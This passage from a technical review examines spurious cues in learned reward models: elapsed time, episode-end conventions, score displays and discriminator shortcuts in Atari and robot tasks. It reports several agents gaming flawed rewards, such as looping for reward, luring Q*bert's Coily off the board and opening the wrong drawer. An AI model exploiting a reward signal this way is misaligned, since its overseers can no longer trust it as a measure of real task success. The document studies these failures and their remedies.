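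Among policies trained on clips, T-REX's Pong policy shows the clearest effect of elapsed time. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and every demonstration was a loss, by 6 points at best and 15.6 on average. Closer losses usually last longer, since losing 21–15 takes 36 rallies and losing 21–0 takes 21. Brown and colleagues found that the reward model had overfitted to these demonstrations and favoured long games without a clear win or loss. The policy trained on it lost by an average of 2 points, which beat the best demonstration, but the reward model gave the agent little incentive to win.

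Endless rallies in Pong don't always mean that the reward model tracks time. Christiano and colleagues also saw them when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. Their agent sometimes avoided losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. They attribute this to a reward model that captured only part of the true reward. An untrained agent loses many points and wins few, so early clips presumably taught the model little except that losing a point is bad. Clips of one to two seconds carry no information about the length of the game. Comparing the predicted rewards for similar idle stretches of a rally early and late in the game would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model that tracks time would give a higher reward to the later one.

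### How an episode ends

In the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used, an episode normally stops when certain measurements leave a set range, for example because the robot has fallen over. This rule reveals part of the task to the agent. If rewards are mostly positive, an agent that falls loses all later reward, so it learns to stay upright even if no judge has commented on falling.

Christiano and colleagues wanted human preferences to be the only source of information about the goal, so they removed all episodes of variable length. In the robot tasks, episodes had ended when certain parameters left a set range. They replaced this rule with a penalty for leaving the range, which the reward model had to learn from comparisons. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when a game ended. The emulator still reset, but the agent experienced one continuous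 episode. When a program that knew the true reward supplied the comparisons instead of people, they added a penalty for the end of a game, except in Pong.

If every episode lasts T steps, the constant b adds b·T to the return of every policy, so it can't change which policy is best. The same is true in an endless episode with discount factor γ, where b adds b/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. The *seals* developers gave their Atari games a constant length, which has the same effect. However, if the reward rises with the position in the game, the agent still has an incentive to avoid a restart, because restarting returns it to opening screens with low predicted rewards.

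In adversarial imitation, this problem can arise regardless of the training data. A network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and it outputs D, the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. Researchers then convert D into a reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the formula used for this conversion can determine whether the agent seeks long or short episodes.

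| Reward formula | Sign | Built-in incentive |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | keep the episode going |
| log D | never positive | end the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either, but mostly negative early in training | end the episode while still a beginner |

The incentive arises because implementations usually give a reward of 0 for every step after an episode ends. An agent therefore gets more reward by prolonging the episode if the reward at each step is always positive, and by ending it early if the reward is always negative.

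The example has a start, a middle state and a goal. The demonstrator goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The step from start to middle makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2 and the first formula gives a reward of 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The step back never occurs in the demonstration, so its reward is 0.

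With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 · 1.10 = 1.78. The detour collects the 0.69 twice and has a return of 2.44, so an agent trained with the first formula gets a higher return by looping than by copying the demonstrator. For the direct route to have the higher return, the reward for the step from start to middle would have to be less than about 2% of the reward for the step to the goal.

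Kostrikov and colleagues also ran the first formula with an untrained network that output 0.5 at every step, which made the reward constant. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling, the agent reached a true return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. It used no demonstrations but still did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for each step the robot stays up, so the agent may have reached 1,000 by doing little more than not falling. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from the demonstrator.

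The same formula failed in two simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. Without a correction for the end of the episode, the agent did not learn the task even from 600 human demonstrations.

The correction is to also learn a reward for the time after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues let each finished episode continue in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and added an input that marks this state. The network can then reward ending an episode based on how closely that resembles what the demonstrator did. In the reaching task, the demonstrator's episodes end at the block, so ending there earns a good reward. With this change, the agent learned both arm tasks quickly. Because the same network also produces the reward for the absorbing state, a constant b added to all rewards again adds b/(1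 − γ) to every trajectory, regardless of length.

### Video models that predict progress

Robotics researchers have increasingly trained reward models to predict progress, the fraction of a task that a robot has completed at each frame of a video. The labels take almost no effort to produce, because frame t of a successful T-frame demonstration gets the label t/T. But this label measures time, so a model can fit it by estimating how far into the video a frame comes.

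In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found this problem without training a model. They gave videos to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, and asked it what percentage of the task was complete at each frame. When the frames came in order, the percentages tended to rise in a straight line for every video, however well or badly the robot was doing, and often regardless of the task description. They hypothesize that such models learn from ordered video during their general training and treat the order itself as a cue.

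Ma and colleagues' method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles a video's frames so that the model has to estimate the task's progress from the content of each image. They keep the first frame in place because many videos look equally plausible backwards. For example, a completely shuffled video of a drawer opening could also be one of a drawer closing. They also reduce every video to 30 frames.

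Ma and colleagues grade GVL's predictions by the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames, which runs from −1 to 1. On videos of successful demonstrations, a model that merely repeated the frame number would score a perfect 1, so a high correlation is informative only if the model isn't given the order. GVL's correlations were mostly high on 1,000 shuffled videos from 50 robot datasets, which shows that it can order frames by their content. However, anything in the picture that changes steadily with time would help it as much as progress on the task does. Failed or hesitant attempts provide a better check, because a model that tracks only elapsed time would still give them a high correlation, while a model that tracks progress should not. Ma and colleagues use low correlations to pick out poor data.

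*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model directly on t/T labels. The model receives a written instruction and the frames up to the current one, but not the video's total length. It can still estimate that length if demonstrations have similar lengths. For a demonstration of 80 or 120 frames, a model that counts frames and assumes a total of 100 would have a root-mean-square error of only 0.12.

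Position codes tell a transformer network where in a sequence each input belongs. Zhang and colleagues point out that a code on every frame would let the model "cheat" by inferring progress from the codes, so they attach one only to the first frame. This makes counting frames harder but probably not impossible. If the network spreads its attention evenly over t frames, the marked first frame gets a weight of 1/t, from which the network can infer t.

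Their other precaution is to train on videos in which counting frames gives the wrong answer. They stop a demonstration at a random frame and append some of the preceding frames in reverse order. A video of a robot grasping a cup now seems to show the robot grasping the cup and then dropping it. The labels fall as the video runs backwards. If a 100-frame demonstration stops at frame 60 and runs back for 30 frames, the label drops from 0.60 to 0.30, but a model that counts frames would predict 0.90 because the video is now 90 frames long.

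Rewinding successful demonstrations produces examples of failure without demonstrators having to record any. These examples only show the robot losing progress it has already made, not standing still or moving without achieving anything. A model could fit the rewound videos by adding progress when the motion looks forward and subtracting it when the motion looks reversed. Zhang and colleagues also train the model to output 0 when the video and the instruction don't match, which covers robots that do a different task.

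They tested the model on 17 simulated tasks that it had not trained on, using failed and partly successful attempts as well as demonstrations. They report improvements of 23% to 74% over other reward models on their reward measures, and twice the performance of competing methods in training policies in simulation. The full system also uses a large set of outside robot videos and extra instructions written by a language model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rewinding or the missing position codes.

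Even a reward model that measures progress perfectly can reward stalling. ReWiND's reward at each step is the predicted progress, a number between 0 and 1, rather than the increase in progress. A robot that holds a cup just short of its target, with predicted progress at 0.9, therefore accumulates a reward of 45 over 50 steps. If placing the cup ends the episode, finishing immediately gives less reward than that unless something else is added. Zhang and colleagues add a success bonus, which a human supervisor gives in their experiments, to encourage the robot to reach the goal even though the predicted rewards may be noisy. Where success ends the episode, the bonus would also have to exceed the reward for waiting.

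## Masking scores, life counters and other status displays

A cue with a fixed place on the screen is easier to remove than elapsed time, because a researcher can cover it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the score area with a black background in all seven of their Atari games. They noted that a network could in theory infer the reward trivially from the score display, and they wanted it to learn from what happens in the game. Later studies adopted this technique, called masking, and some extended it to life counters, fuel gauges and other status displays.

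### The procedure

The researcher first finds the display's pixels. Raw Atari frames are 210 pixels high and 160 wide, and the score usually takes up a small rectangle near an edge. Comparing frames with different scores shows where the rectangle begins and ends. The mask is an array the same shape as the frame, with a 0 inside the rectangle and a 1 everywhere else. The program sets every pixel marked 0 to the same value, usually black. Blurring the area or filling it with its average brightness would leave a trace of the score, since an 8 lights up more pixels than a 1.

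Most programs shrink the frames to 84 by 84 pixels before the network receives them. It is safest to apply the mask before shrinking, because shrinking can mix neighbouring pixels. Suppose the digits fill rows 9 to 18 of the raw frame, counting from 0, and each row of the small frame averages 2.5 raw rows. The digits then affect rows 3 to 7 of the small frame. Someone who divides the coordinates by 2.5 and rounds to the nearest row would mask only rows 4 to 7, and 40% of row 3 would still come from the digits.

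The mask has to cover all four frames in the stack. If it covered only the newest one, a change in the score would appear one step later, in the older frames. That delay protected the Breakout model, but it doesn't protect a model trained on comparisons of clips.

The reward model also needs the same mask during training and when it later scores the agent. The Seaquest model's predictions became noisy because the digits were removed only during scoring. Masking the digits only during training would give the network a kind of input that was absent from its training data.

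Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found by accident that score masks have to match closely between demonstrations and live play. They combined preference comparisons with expert demonstrations and trained the policy partly on the recorded frames. At one point, they blanked the score slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the live game, and the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. They tried to make the agent less sensitive to such differences by adding noise and more regularization, but every attempt hurt performance significantly.

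The seals package includes MaskScoreWrapper, which masks every frame a game produces, including the first frame after a reset. The user supplies a list of rectangles and can choose a fill colour other than black. The wrapper checks only that each rectangle's coordinates increase. The x coordinate refers to the first dimension of the array, which in a raw Atari frame counts rows from the top. A user who takes x to be horizontal will cover the wrong part of the screen without getting an error message, so it helps to look at a few masked frames before training.

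Version 0.2 of the package added score masking to seven of its Atari environments, according to HumanCompatibleAI's change log, *Releases*. Other common tools leave the score in place. For example, the preprocessing in Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, part of a popular reinforcement learning library, shrinks the image and converts it to greyscale but doesn't mask the score.

### Whether to mask the policy's view

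Researchers can hide the score from the reward model without hiding it from the policy. The policy never receives the judges' labels, so it can't learn from the score on its screen which behaviour they preferred.

Hiding displays from the policy can also make it play worse. A player with one life left or little fuel should act differently from one with plenty, and a policy that cannot see these displays has to act without that information. It therefore makes sense to mask only the reward model's input, and the masks that Brown and colleagues describe for T-REX apply to "learning and predicting rewards". Christiano's and Ibarz's teams gave the policy and the reward model the same frames, so the score was missing from both. MaskScoreWrapper also hides the score from both, because it changes the frames before either network receives them.

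Benchmark policies trained on the true reward should see the same screen as policies trained on the learned reward. In Michaud's experiment, even the policies trained on the true reward did worse with the score removed. If only one of the policies being compared can see the score, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of that difference for a flaw in the reward model.

### What T-REX masked

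Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of lives in all eight of their Atari games, plus other displays in four of them.

| Game | Masked display | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | Score | The points so far |
| All eight | Number of lives | Deaths so far and, in some games, points |
| Beam Rider | Sector number | How far the player has advanced |
| Beam Rider | Enemy ships left | Each hit, because the count drops |
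| Enduro | Lower half of the dashboard | The car's position in the race, which changes with overtaking |
| Seaquest | Divers found | Each diver picked up |
| Seaquest | Oxygen meter | Time since the submarine last surfaced |
| Hero | Power level | Time spent, because the power runs down |
| Hero | Inventory | Which supplies the player has used |

They explain that they didn't want the network to "only look at the score and recognize, say, the number of significant digits". Counting digits is much easier than reading them. A score of 110 has one more digit than a score of 90, so a model that only counted digits could rank many pairs of clips correctly. But it would be of little use beyond the demonstrations. The best Seaquest demonstration scored 600, and a digit counter would give the same reward at 600 as at 999.

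Christiano's list was shorter, with only the enemy ship count in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro besides the score. The difference may partly reflect the labels. Christiano's contractors had instructions to ignore how many lives the agent had or how advanced its level was, and to judge only what happened in the clip. A display therefore helps predict their labels mostly by changing during the clip, as the ship count does. In T-REX, each clip gets the rank of its whole game, so a display that records earlier success, such as the sector number, can also help predict the label.

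A life counter can reveal the score even when the digits are blacked out. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the Atari environments, a Seaquest player starts with three submarines in reserve and gets another for every 10,000 points, so more than three in reserve means the score has passed 10,000. This would not have mattered in T-REX, whose demonstrations scored at most 600, but Ibarz's expert averaged 74,374. In some of Ibarz's experiments, a program labelled clips from the expert as better than clips from the early agent. Ibarz and colleagues mention masking only the score, so their reward model could have got some of these labels right by counting submarines. They don't report whether it did.

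### Results with masks

The table shows the true scores of the T-REX policies, averaged over 30 games, for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 |

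The policies beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. They failed only in Hero, where the player finds a way through a maze, blows up walls and rescues people. Brown and colleagues attribute this failure to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. Hiding the power level and inventory might have contributed, but they didn't test this.

A high score doesn't prove that the reward model is sound. The Q*bert model extrapolated poorly, yet the policy trained on it scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The policy earned points by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown.

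These results don't show how much the masks mattered, because neither Brown and colleagues nor Christiano's and Ibarz's teams report a run without them. Michaud and colleagues come closest to a comparison, but they trained all their reward models with the score visible. A direct test would train two reward models on the same labelled clips, one with masks and one without, and then train several policies on each, all with the same view of the game. The unmasked model might well produce better policies, but that would not be an argument against masking in benchmarks that stand in for tasks without a scoreboard.

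### Cues that remained after masking

Brown and colleagues drew attention maps to check what their masked models relied on. They covered one 3×3-pixel patch at a time with the game's background colour, in each of the four frames, and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. For each game, they show the maps for the frames with the highest and lowest predicted reward.

The maps look reassuring in several games. The Pong model depended mainly on the ball, and the Seaquest model on the submarine and nearby enemies. In Enduro, however, where the mask covered only the lower half of the dashboard, the predicted reward depended partly on the odometer in both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated frames.

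Enduro's odometer may be almost as informative as the score. Ibarz and colleagues write that the player earns points continuously, at a rate proportional to the car's speed. If so, the distance driven is proportional to the points earned, and the odometer is a second score display. The speedometer that Christiano's team blanked would correspond to the reward at the current step, and the odometer to the return so far.

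The labels in Enduro also favoured a running total, the distance shown on the odometer. The policy scored no points when the reward model was trained on short clips, so Brown and colleagues trained it on pairs of whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame. The better game usually shows a higher distance for much of its length. The Enduro policy still scored seven times as much as the best demonstration, so relying partly on the odometer did not prevent good driving and may have helped. But that reliance makes the result weaker evidence that the model learned to judge driving from the road. Repeating the experiment with the whole dashboard masked would show how much the odometer contributed.

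Some games also show the score through the objects in play. The Breakout model put most of its weight on the remaining bricks, with some on the ball and the paddle. Since points come from breaking bricks, the gaps in the wall show roughly how many points the player has earned. Masking the wall would remove this cue, but it would also remove the bricks the player has to break. Space Invaders has a similar problem, because the number of aliens left shows how many the player has shot.

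### Masks that hide something important

The oxygen meter in Seaquest is a plausible spurious cue because it falls at a constant rate and therefore works as a clock. But the submarine blows up if it runs out of air, so the meter also shows whether the player is in danger.

The reward model doesn't need the air meter if the reward is the points gained at each step. The air supply then matters only through later events, and the policy can learn to surface because blowing up loses it reward. If the judges also care about the danger itself, the model needs the meter as an input. Christiano's contractors were told to treat running out of air as very bad. A model without the meter could learn to penalise the explosion, but not letting the air run low beforehand.

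The policy needs the meter in either case to decide when to surface. T-REX's mask list would therefore do more damage if a programmer applied it to the whole game with a tool like MaskScoreWrapper.

The published Seaquest scores don't show how much hiding the meter hurts performance, because the low scores have several possible causes. Ibarz and colleagues mention no mask on the meter, yet their agent never learned to surface. It scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same kind of agent trained on the true reward. They blame the removal of episode boundaries, since the agent gained more from extra time shooting enemies than it lost from the small penalty for ending a game. They also say the preferences did not capture how much more the player earns by bringing a full load of divers to the surface. T-REX, which masked the meter, scored somewhat higher, but it used different data and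 a different algorithm. Tien and colleagues tested the effect of hiding causal features more directly in their robot feeding task and found that it can be harmful.

### Knowing what to mask

Masking only works on cues that somebody has already identified. A score is an obvious candidate because people can read it, but the odometer shows that even careful researchers can miss a display on a screen they are checking. The two teams also masked different parts of Enduro's dashboard, so deciding what to mask involves judgement and can affect comparisons between studies.

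*OCAtari* (2023) presents a tool that extracts the objects in Atari games and their positions. It can list display elements such as the score and lives separately from the objects in play, so researchers don't have to measure rectangles by hand. They still have to decide whether an oxygen meter, for example, is a leak or a legitimate input.

Another approach is to mask everything except what the agent is supposed to use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) does this for policies by detecting the moving objects in a game and hiding the background, and it reports that the policies are more robust to visual changes. A similar filter for reward models would remove background cues that nobody had thought of. However, it would keep any spurious correlate that belongs to a detected object, such as the colour of the box that the robot arm should pick up. The researcher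 would also still have to remove the score if the detector treated its changing digits as an object.

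## Spurious cues in rewards learned from demonstrations

Masking is harder to apply to a reward learned from demonstrations, because the reward can depend on a cue anywhere in the image. The network learns whatever distinguishes the demonstrator's recordings from the agent's. The colour of the robot's gripper or the position of an unrelated block can distinguish them as effectively as skill does.

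### How a classifier becomes a reward

Researchers call the classifier in adversarial imitation the discriminator. Its output, D, is the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. It trains in alternation with the policy, so it adapts to each change in the agent's behaviour. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known version, GAIL. Its discriminator maximises

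E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s, a))]

and the agent's reward is −log(1 − D(s, a)), the formula that encourages long episodes.

(Ho and Ermon let D stand for the probability that the data came from the agent and treat log D as a cost, which comes to the same thing.)

Write p_E for how often the demonstrator visits a state and takes a given action there, and p_A for how often the agent does. With equal amounts of data from both, the best possible discriminator is

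D(s, a) = p_E(s, a) / [p_E(s, a) + p_A(s, a)]

If the agent imitates perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is a constant 0.69. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward to keep and reuse. Their method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)]

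f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). g is the reward to keep, and h absorbs potential shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state and some technical conditions hold. But the proof applies to the end of successful training, when the policy reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, and an agent whose camera images always look different from the demonstrator's can't reach that point.

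### Any difference between the recordings will do

These formulas contain no term for the task. If the gripper is dark in every demonstration and light in every run by the agent, the best discriminator outputs 0 for all of the agent's frames, whatever the agent does, so GAIL's reward is 0 everywhere.

An imperfect cue can do nearly as much damage as a perfect one. Suppose frames of the robot gripping a block are four times as common in the demonstrations as in the agent's data, and frames of it missing the block are four times as common in the agent's data. D is then 0.8 for gripping and 0.2 for missing, and the rewards are 1.61 and 0.22. Now suppose the lighting in the agent's recordings is a thousand times as common in its data as in the demonstrations, whether the robot grips or misses. The odds that a frame came from the demonstrator fall by a factor of 1,000 for both, and the rewards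 fall to 0.0040 and 0.0002. Gripping still earns more than missing, but the difference is about 370 times smaller.

AIRL's reward should be affected less, because it equals the logarithm of the odds. The lighting subtracts 6.9 from both rewards and leaves the gap of 2.77 unchanged. But this assumes that the discriminator has learned to recognize gripping. A network that already separates the data by lighting makes almost no errors, so it has little left to learn from. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards*, or *NEAR* (2025), describes this as a general weakness of adversarial imitation, because early in training the discriminator quickly learns to separate the two data sets perfectly and the agent's reward becomes nearly constant.

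Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that as the agent's behaviour approaches the demonstrator's, the relevant features become less useful to the discriminator, so it has to rely more on irrelevant ones. They also compare adversarial imitation with image generation, where adversarial training first succeeded. An image generator controls every pixel its discriminator receives, but a robot's policy can't change the brightness of the room or the objects' starting positions.

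GAIL can work very well when there are few such differences. In most of Ho and Ermon's simulated robot tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. The expert was a trained policy with the same simulated body as the agent, and the networks received physical measurements instead of images.

Some irrelevant differences come from the demonstrators. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) describes a problem with pooling recordings from several experts under the single label "expert". If one expert prefers a certain route and supplies much of the data, the learned reward can treat that route as part of the task.

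### The brake light and cues that the agent controls

In the brake-light example of de Haan and colleagues, a network copies a driver's actions without a reward model. An identical network that can't see the dashboard drives well. They also cite another group's driving results from a realistic video game. Policies that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than policies that did not, but they covered 145 units of distance compared with 269 and had about twice as many collisions.

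The same thing happens with real robots. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls in the demonstrations usually had a white background. When tested against a white background, the policy learned from these demonstrations often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Removing the demonstrations that caused these failures raised its success rate to 84%.

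A discriminator would treat the brake light differently, because it also trains on the agent's behaviour. Suppose it starts out rewarding any frame with the light on. The agent learns to brake constantly, so the light is soon on in far more of its frames than in the demonstrator's. In the next round, the discriminator lowers its output for those frames, and the reward for constant braking disappears. The reward for the lamp with a switch in the coin example would disappear in the same way.

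Adversarial training tends to correct cues that the agent can exploit, but it can't remove differences from the demonstrations that the agent can't change. The correction also stops once researchers freeze the reward and use it to train another policy, and AIRL is designed to produce rewards for this kind of reuse.

### Gripper colour and extra blocks

Żołna and colleagues tested GAIL on simulated robot arms. They collected 100 human demonstrations per task by remote control. The discriminator received single camera frames without actions. They used the true reward only for evaluation and reported it instead of success rates. It was 1 for every step in which the task was solved, so the maximum over a 200-step episode was 200.

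They began with four tasks without deliberate spurious cues: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Plain GAIL's best result was a passable one on lifting. Their method, TRAIL, reached expert level on all four.

Part of the improvement came from actor early stopping. Once an agent succeeds, its frames look like the demonstrator's, so the discriminator can distinguish them only by irrelevant features. The researchers therefore restarted an episode when the discriminator's output had exceeded its median for that episode for 10 consecutive steps. They also added early stopping to GAIL, so it differed from TRAIL only in lacking TRAIL's constraint on the discriminator.

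They then made the demonstrator's gripper darker than the agent's, to imitate the scratches and wear that change a real robot's appearance. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, while TRAIL did better than the human demonstrators.

In another version, the gripper looked the same but two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green, lay on the table. The results table gives the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training. Data augmentation randomly changes the images, for example their brightness, contrast and cropping.

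| Task | Data augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | yes | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lifting | no | about 115 | about 165 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | yes | about 30 | about 180 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | no | about 5 | about 10 |

Adding extra blocks cut GAIL's reward by more than 80%, even though the demonstrator and the agent worked in the same simulator with the same robot. Żołna and colleagues found that the discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could attribute any other arrangement to the agent.

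Two further tests support this explanation. GAIL did much better when the agent's training episodes started from the arrangements in the demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator also classified 25 new demonstrations as the agent's work, with outputs below 0.5, while its outputs for the original demonstrations approached 1. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar outputs for both sets.

Success at plain lifting was weak evidence of a good reward. One agent received a reward of 1 for every demonstration frame and 0 for every frame of its own, which gave it no information about how well it was doing. It still reached about half of TRAIL's reward on lifting, presumably because its training data included the demonstrations. With the extra blocks, its reward stayed below 5.

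### The constraint on the discriminator

TRAIL needs two sets of frames that differ only in irrelevant ways, one from the demonstrations and one from the agent's episodes. Żołna and colleagues used the first 10 frames of each episode. The robot barely moves in these frames, so a discriminator that can tell the two sets apart must be using the gripper's colour, the arrangement of the blocks or something similar.

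Let G be GAIL's objective on an ordinary batch, and let G₀ be the same objective on a batch of early frames. The discriminator maximises

G − G₀ if its accuracy on the early frames is at least ½, and G otherwise

If the discriminator classifies 14 of 20 early frames correctly, the minus sign pushes its outputs for these frames towards the wrong answers, so it unlearns whatever cue it was using. Once it gets only 9 right, the extra term switches off. Without this threshold, training could continue until the discriminator reliably labelled early frames backwards, which would also require it to recognise the cue.

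The method worked well with anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames, and performance declined gradually beyond that. Recordings of a robot moving at random in both the demonstrator's and the agent's settings worked about as well as early frames, but making them requires access to the demonstrator's setting.

General remedies were less effective. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, helped GAIL slightly but failed with the extra blocks. Żołna and colleagues argue that stronger regularisation could backfire when the irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the relevant one. The discriminator also can't ignore all block positions, because it needs the position of the block the robot should lift.

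The paper concludes that TRAIL needs no knowledge of possible spurious cues. That is true of individual cues, but choosing the early frames assumes that the irrelevant differences are visible before the robot starts work. The constraint would miss a shadow that falls across the table halfway through the demonstrations, or a human operator's habit of pausing before each grasp. It also failed with the extra blocks when the researchers left out data augmentation, as the last row of the table shows.

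### Demonstrations in video games

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, adapted AIRL to Atari. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, to produce compact descriptions of frames as input for the reward network. They list the current score among the things a description of a Pong frame should contain. They don't mention masking or identify the score display as a problem.

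They were concerned that the discriminator might memorise its eight demonstrations, so they tested it on new games by the same expert. A discriminator that hadn't overfitted should be wrong about half the time on these games. The error rate was far higher with small training sets, and larger sets reduced it drastically.

In the racing game Enduro, the best policies learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. They scored some points, but the expert scored more than 400. Tucker and colleagues note that the background and the cars change colour as the game goes on. Colour could therefore distinguish the agent's frames from the expert's if they came from different stages of the race. The odometer or the score could also distinguish them, since the expert drives further. The paper doesn't test whether any of these cues contributed to the poor result.

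### Robot rewards in 2025 and 2026

Normal-looking training statistics don't guarantee a useful reward. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game played with a peg and a ball, a GAIL discriminator trained stably, with an accuracy of 55–60%, but the resulting policy played badly. The discriminator's output fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. Staying close to the ball is useful, and the expert's own reward included a term for it, but an agent can do so without ever scoring. The researchers also suspect that the discriminator could tell the expert from the agent by the size of their movements alone.

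Other learned rewards depend on where things are in the image or the room. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compares rewards for the same robot run filmed from two camera positions. Rewards from ReWiND, the progress model trained on rewound videos, changed by 18.5%, while those from the paper's own model changed by 3.2%. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), several models received corrections to a robot's movements and had to learn from them that a laptop mattered. All of them instead assigned high values to the area where the laptop and a cup originally stood.

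Many robot systems now use a success classifier instead of a discriminator. In *PAKT* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 when a classifier given wrist-camera images estimates a success probability above 0.85, and 0 otherwise. If such a classifier stays fixed while the policy trains, nothing corrects it when the policy learns to exploit a spurious cue.

*Robometer* (2026) reports that RoboReward, a model that rates robot videos from 1 to 5, often gave the top rating in cluttered scenes when the robot handled the wrong object. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) then found the same weakness in Robometer's own reward model. In its test, a simulated robot had to open the middle of several drawers, and opening the upper one instead counted as a wrong-drawer failure. Training on Robometer's reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but it also raised wrong-drawer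 failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's true signal raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error.

The usual checks missed this. Overall, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because little happened in most of the failed attempts. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54%, close to chance.

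Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises large departures from the initial policy. At the optimum, the frequency of each outcome is its initial frequency times an exponential function of its reward. For example, if opening either drawer scores 0.6, other failures score 0.2 and the factor is exp(2 × score), successes rise from 17.2% to 27.7% and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to 22.7%, while attempts in which little happened become less common. A rising success rate is therefore not evidence that the reward model can tell the drawers apart.

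The effect carried over to a physical robot. Over 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts, the policies trained on Robometer's reward in 24.2%, and those trained on the true signal in 10.0%. The researchers then re-rendered each simulated run with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position, and computed the reward from those images instead. The upper drawer, which was partly open from the start, now looked as if the robot hadn't moved it, so opening it further no longer counted as progress. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of the physical trials. Like TRAIL's use of early frames, this fix needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene and a way to tell which objects the instruction names.

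## What preference-trained rewards relied on in simulated robot tasks

Luo and colleagues could count wrong-drawer failures because their simulator records which drawer the robot opens. A simulator allows an even closer check when the reward model receives a list of physical measurements instead of images, because the true reward is then a formula and researchers can look up whether each measurement appears in it. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on tasks of this kind in a study presented in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They describe it as the first systematic study of causal confusion in learned reward functions, and published their code and training data.

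### The tasks and their inputs

The main experiments use three tasks. In Reacher, a flat robot arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a patient's arm. Two further tasks are Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run.

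The true reward in Reacher is the simplest. At each step it is

reward = −‖fingertip − target‖ − ‖action‖²

so the arm loses reward for being far from the target and for using force on its joints. The reward model receives 13 numbers. Five of them are in the formula: the three coordinates of the difference between fingertip and target, and the two joint torques. The other eight are distractors, namely the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the angular velocities of the joints.

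In Feeding, the true reward also depends on how much food reaches the mouth, lands on the floor or hits the patient, and on how hard the robot presses. Tien and colleagues added to the simulators' default inputs until the reward model could observe everything the true reward depended on. The table gives their input counts for the tasks whose inputs they list.

| Task | Causal inputs | Distractor inputs |
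|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5 | 8 |
| Feeding | 19 | 21 |
| Itch Scratching | 19 | 23 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 1 |

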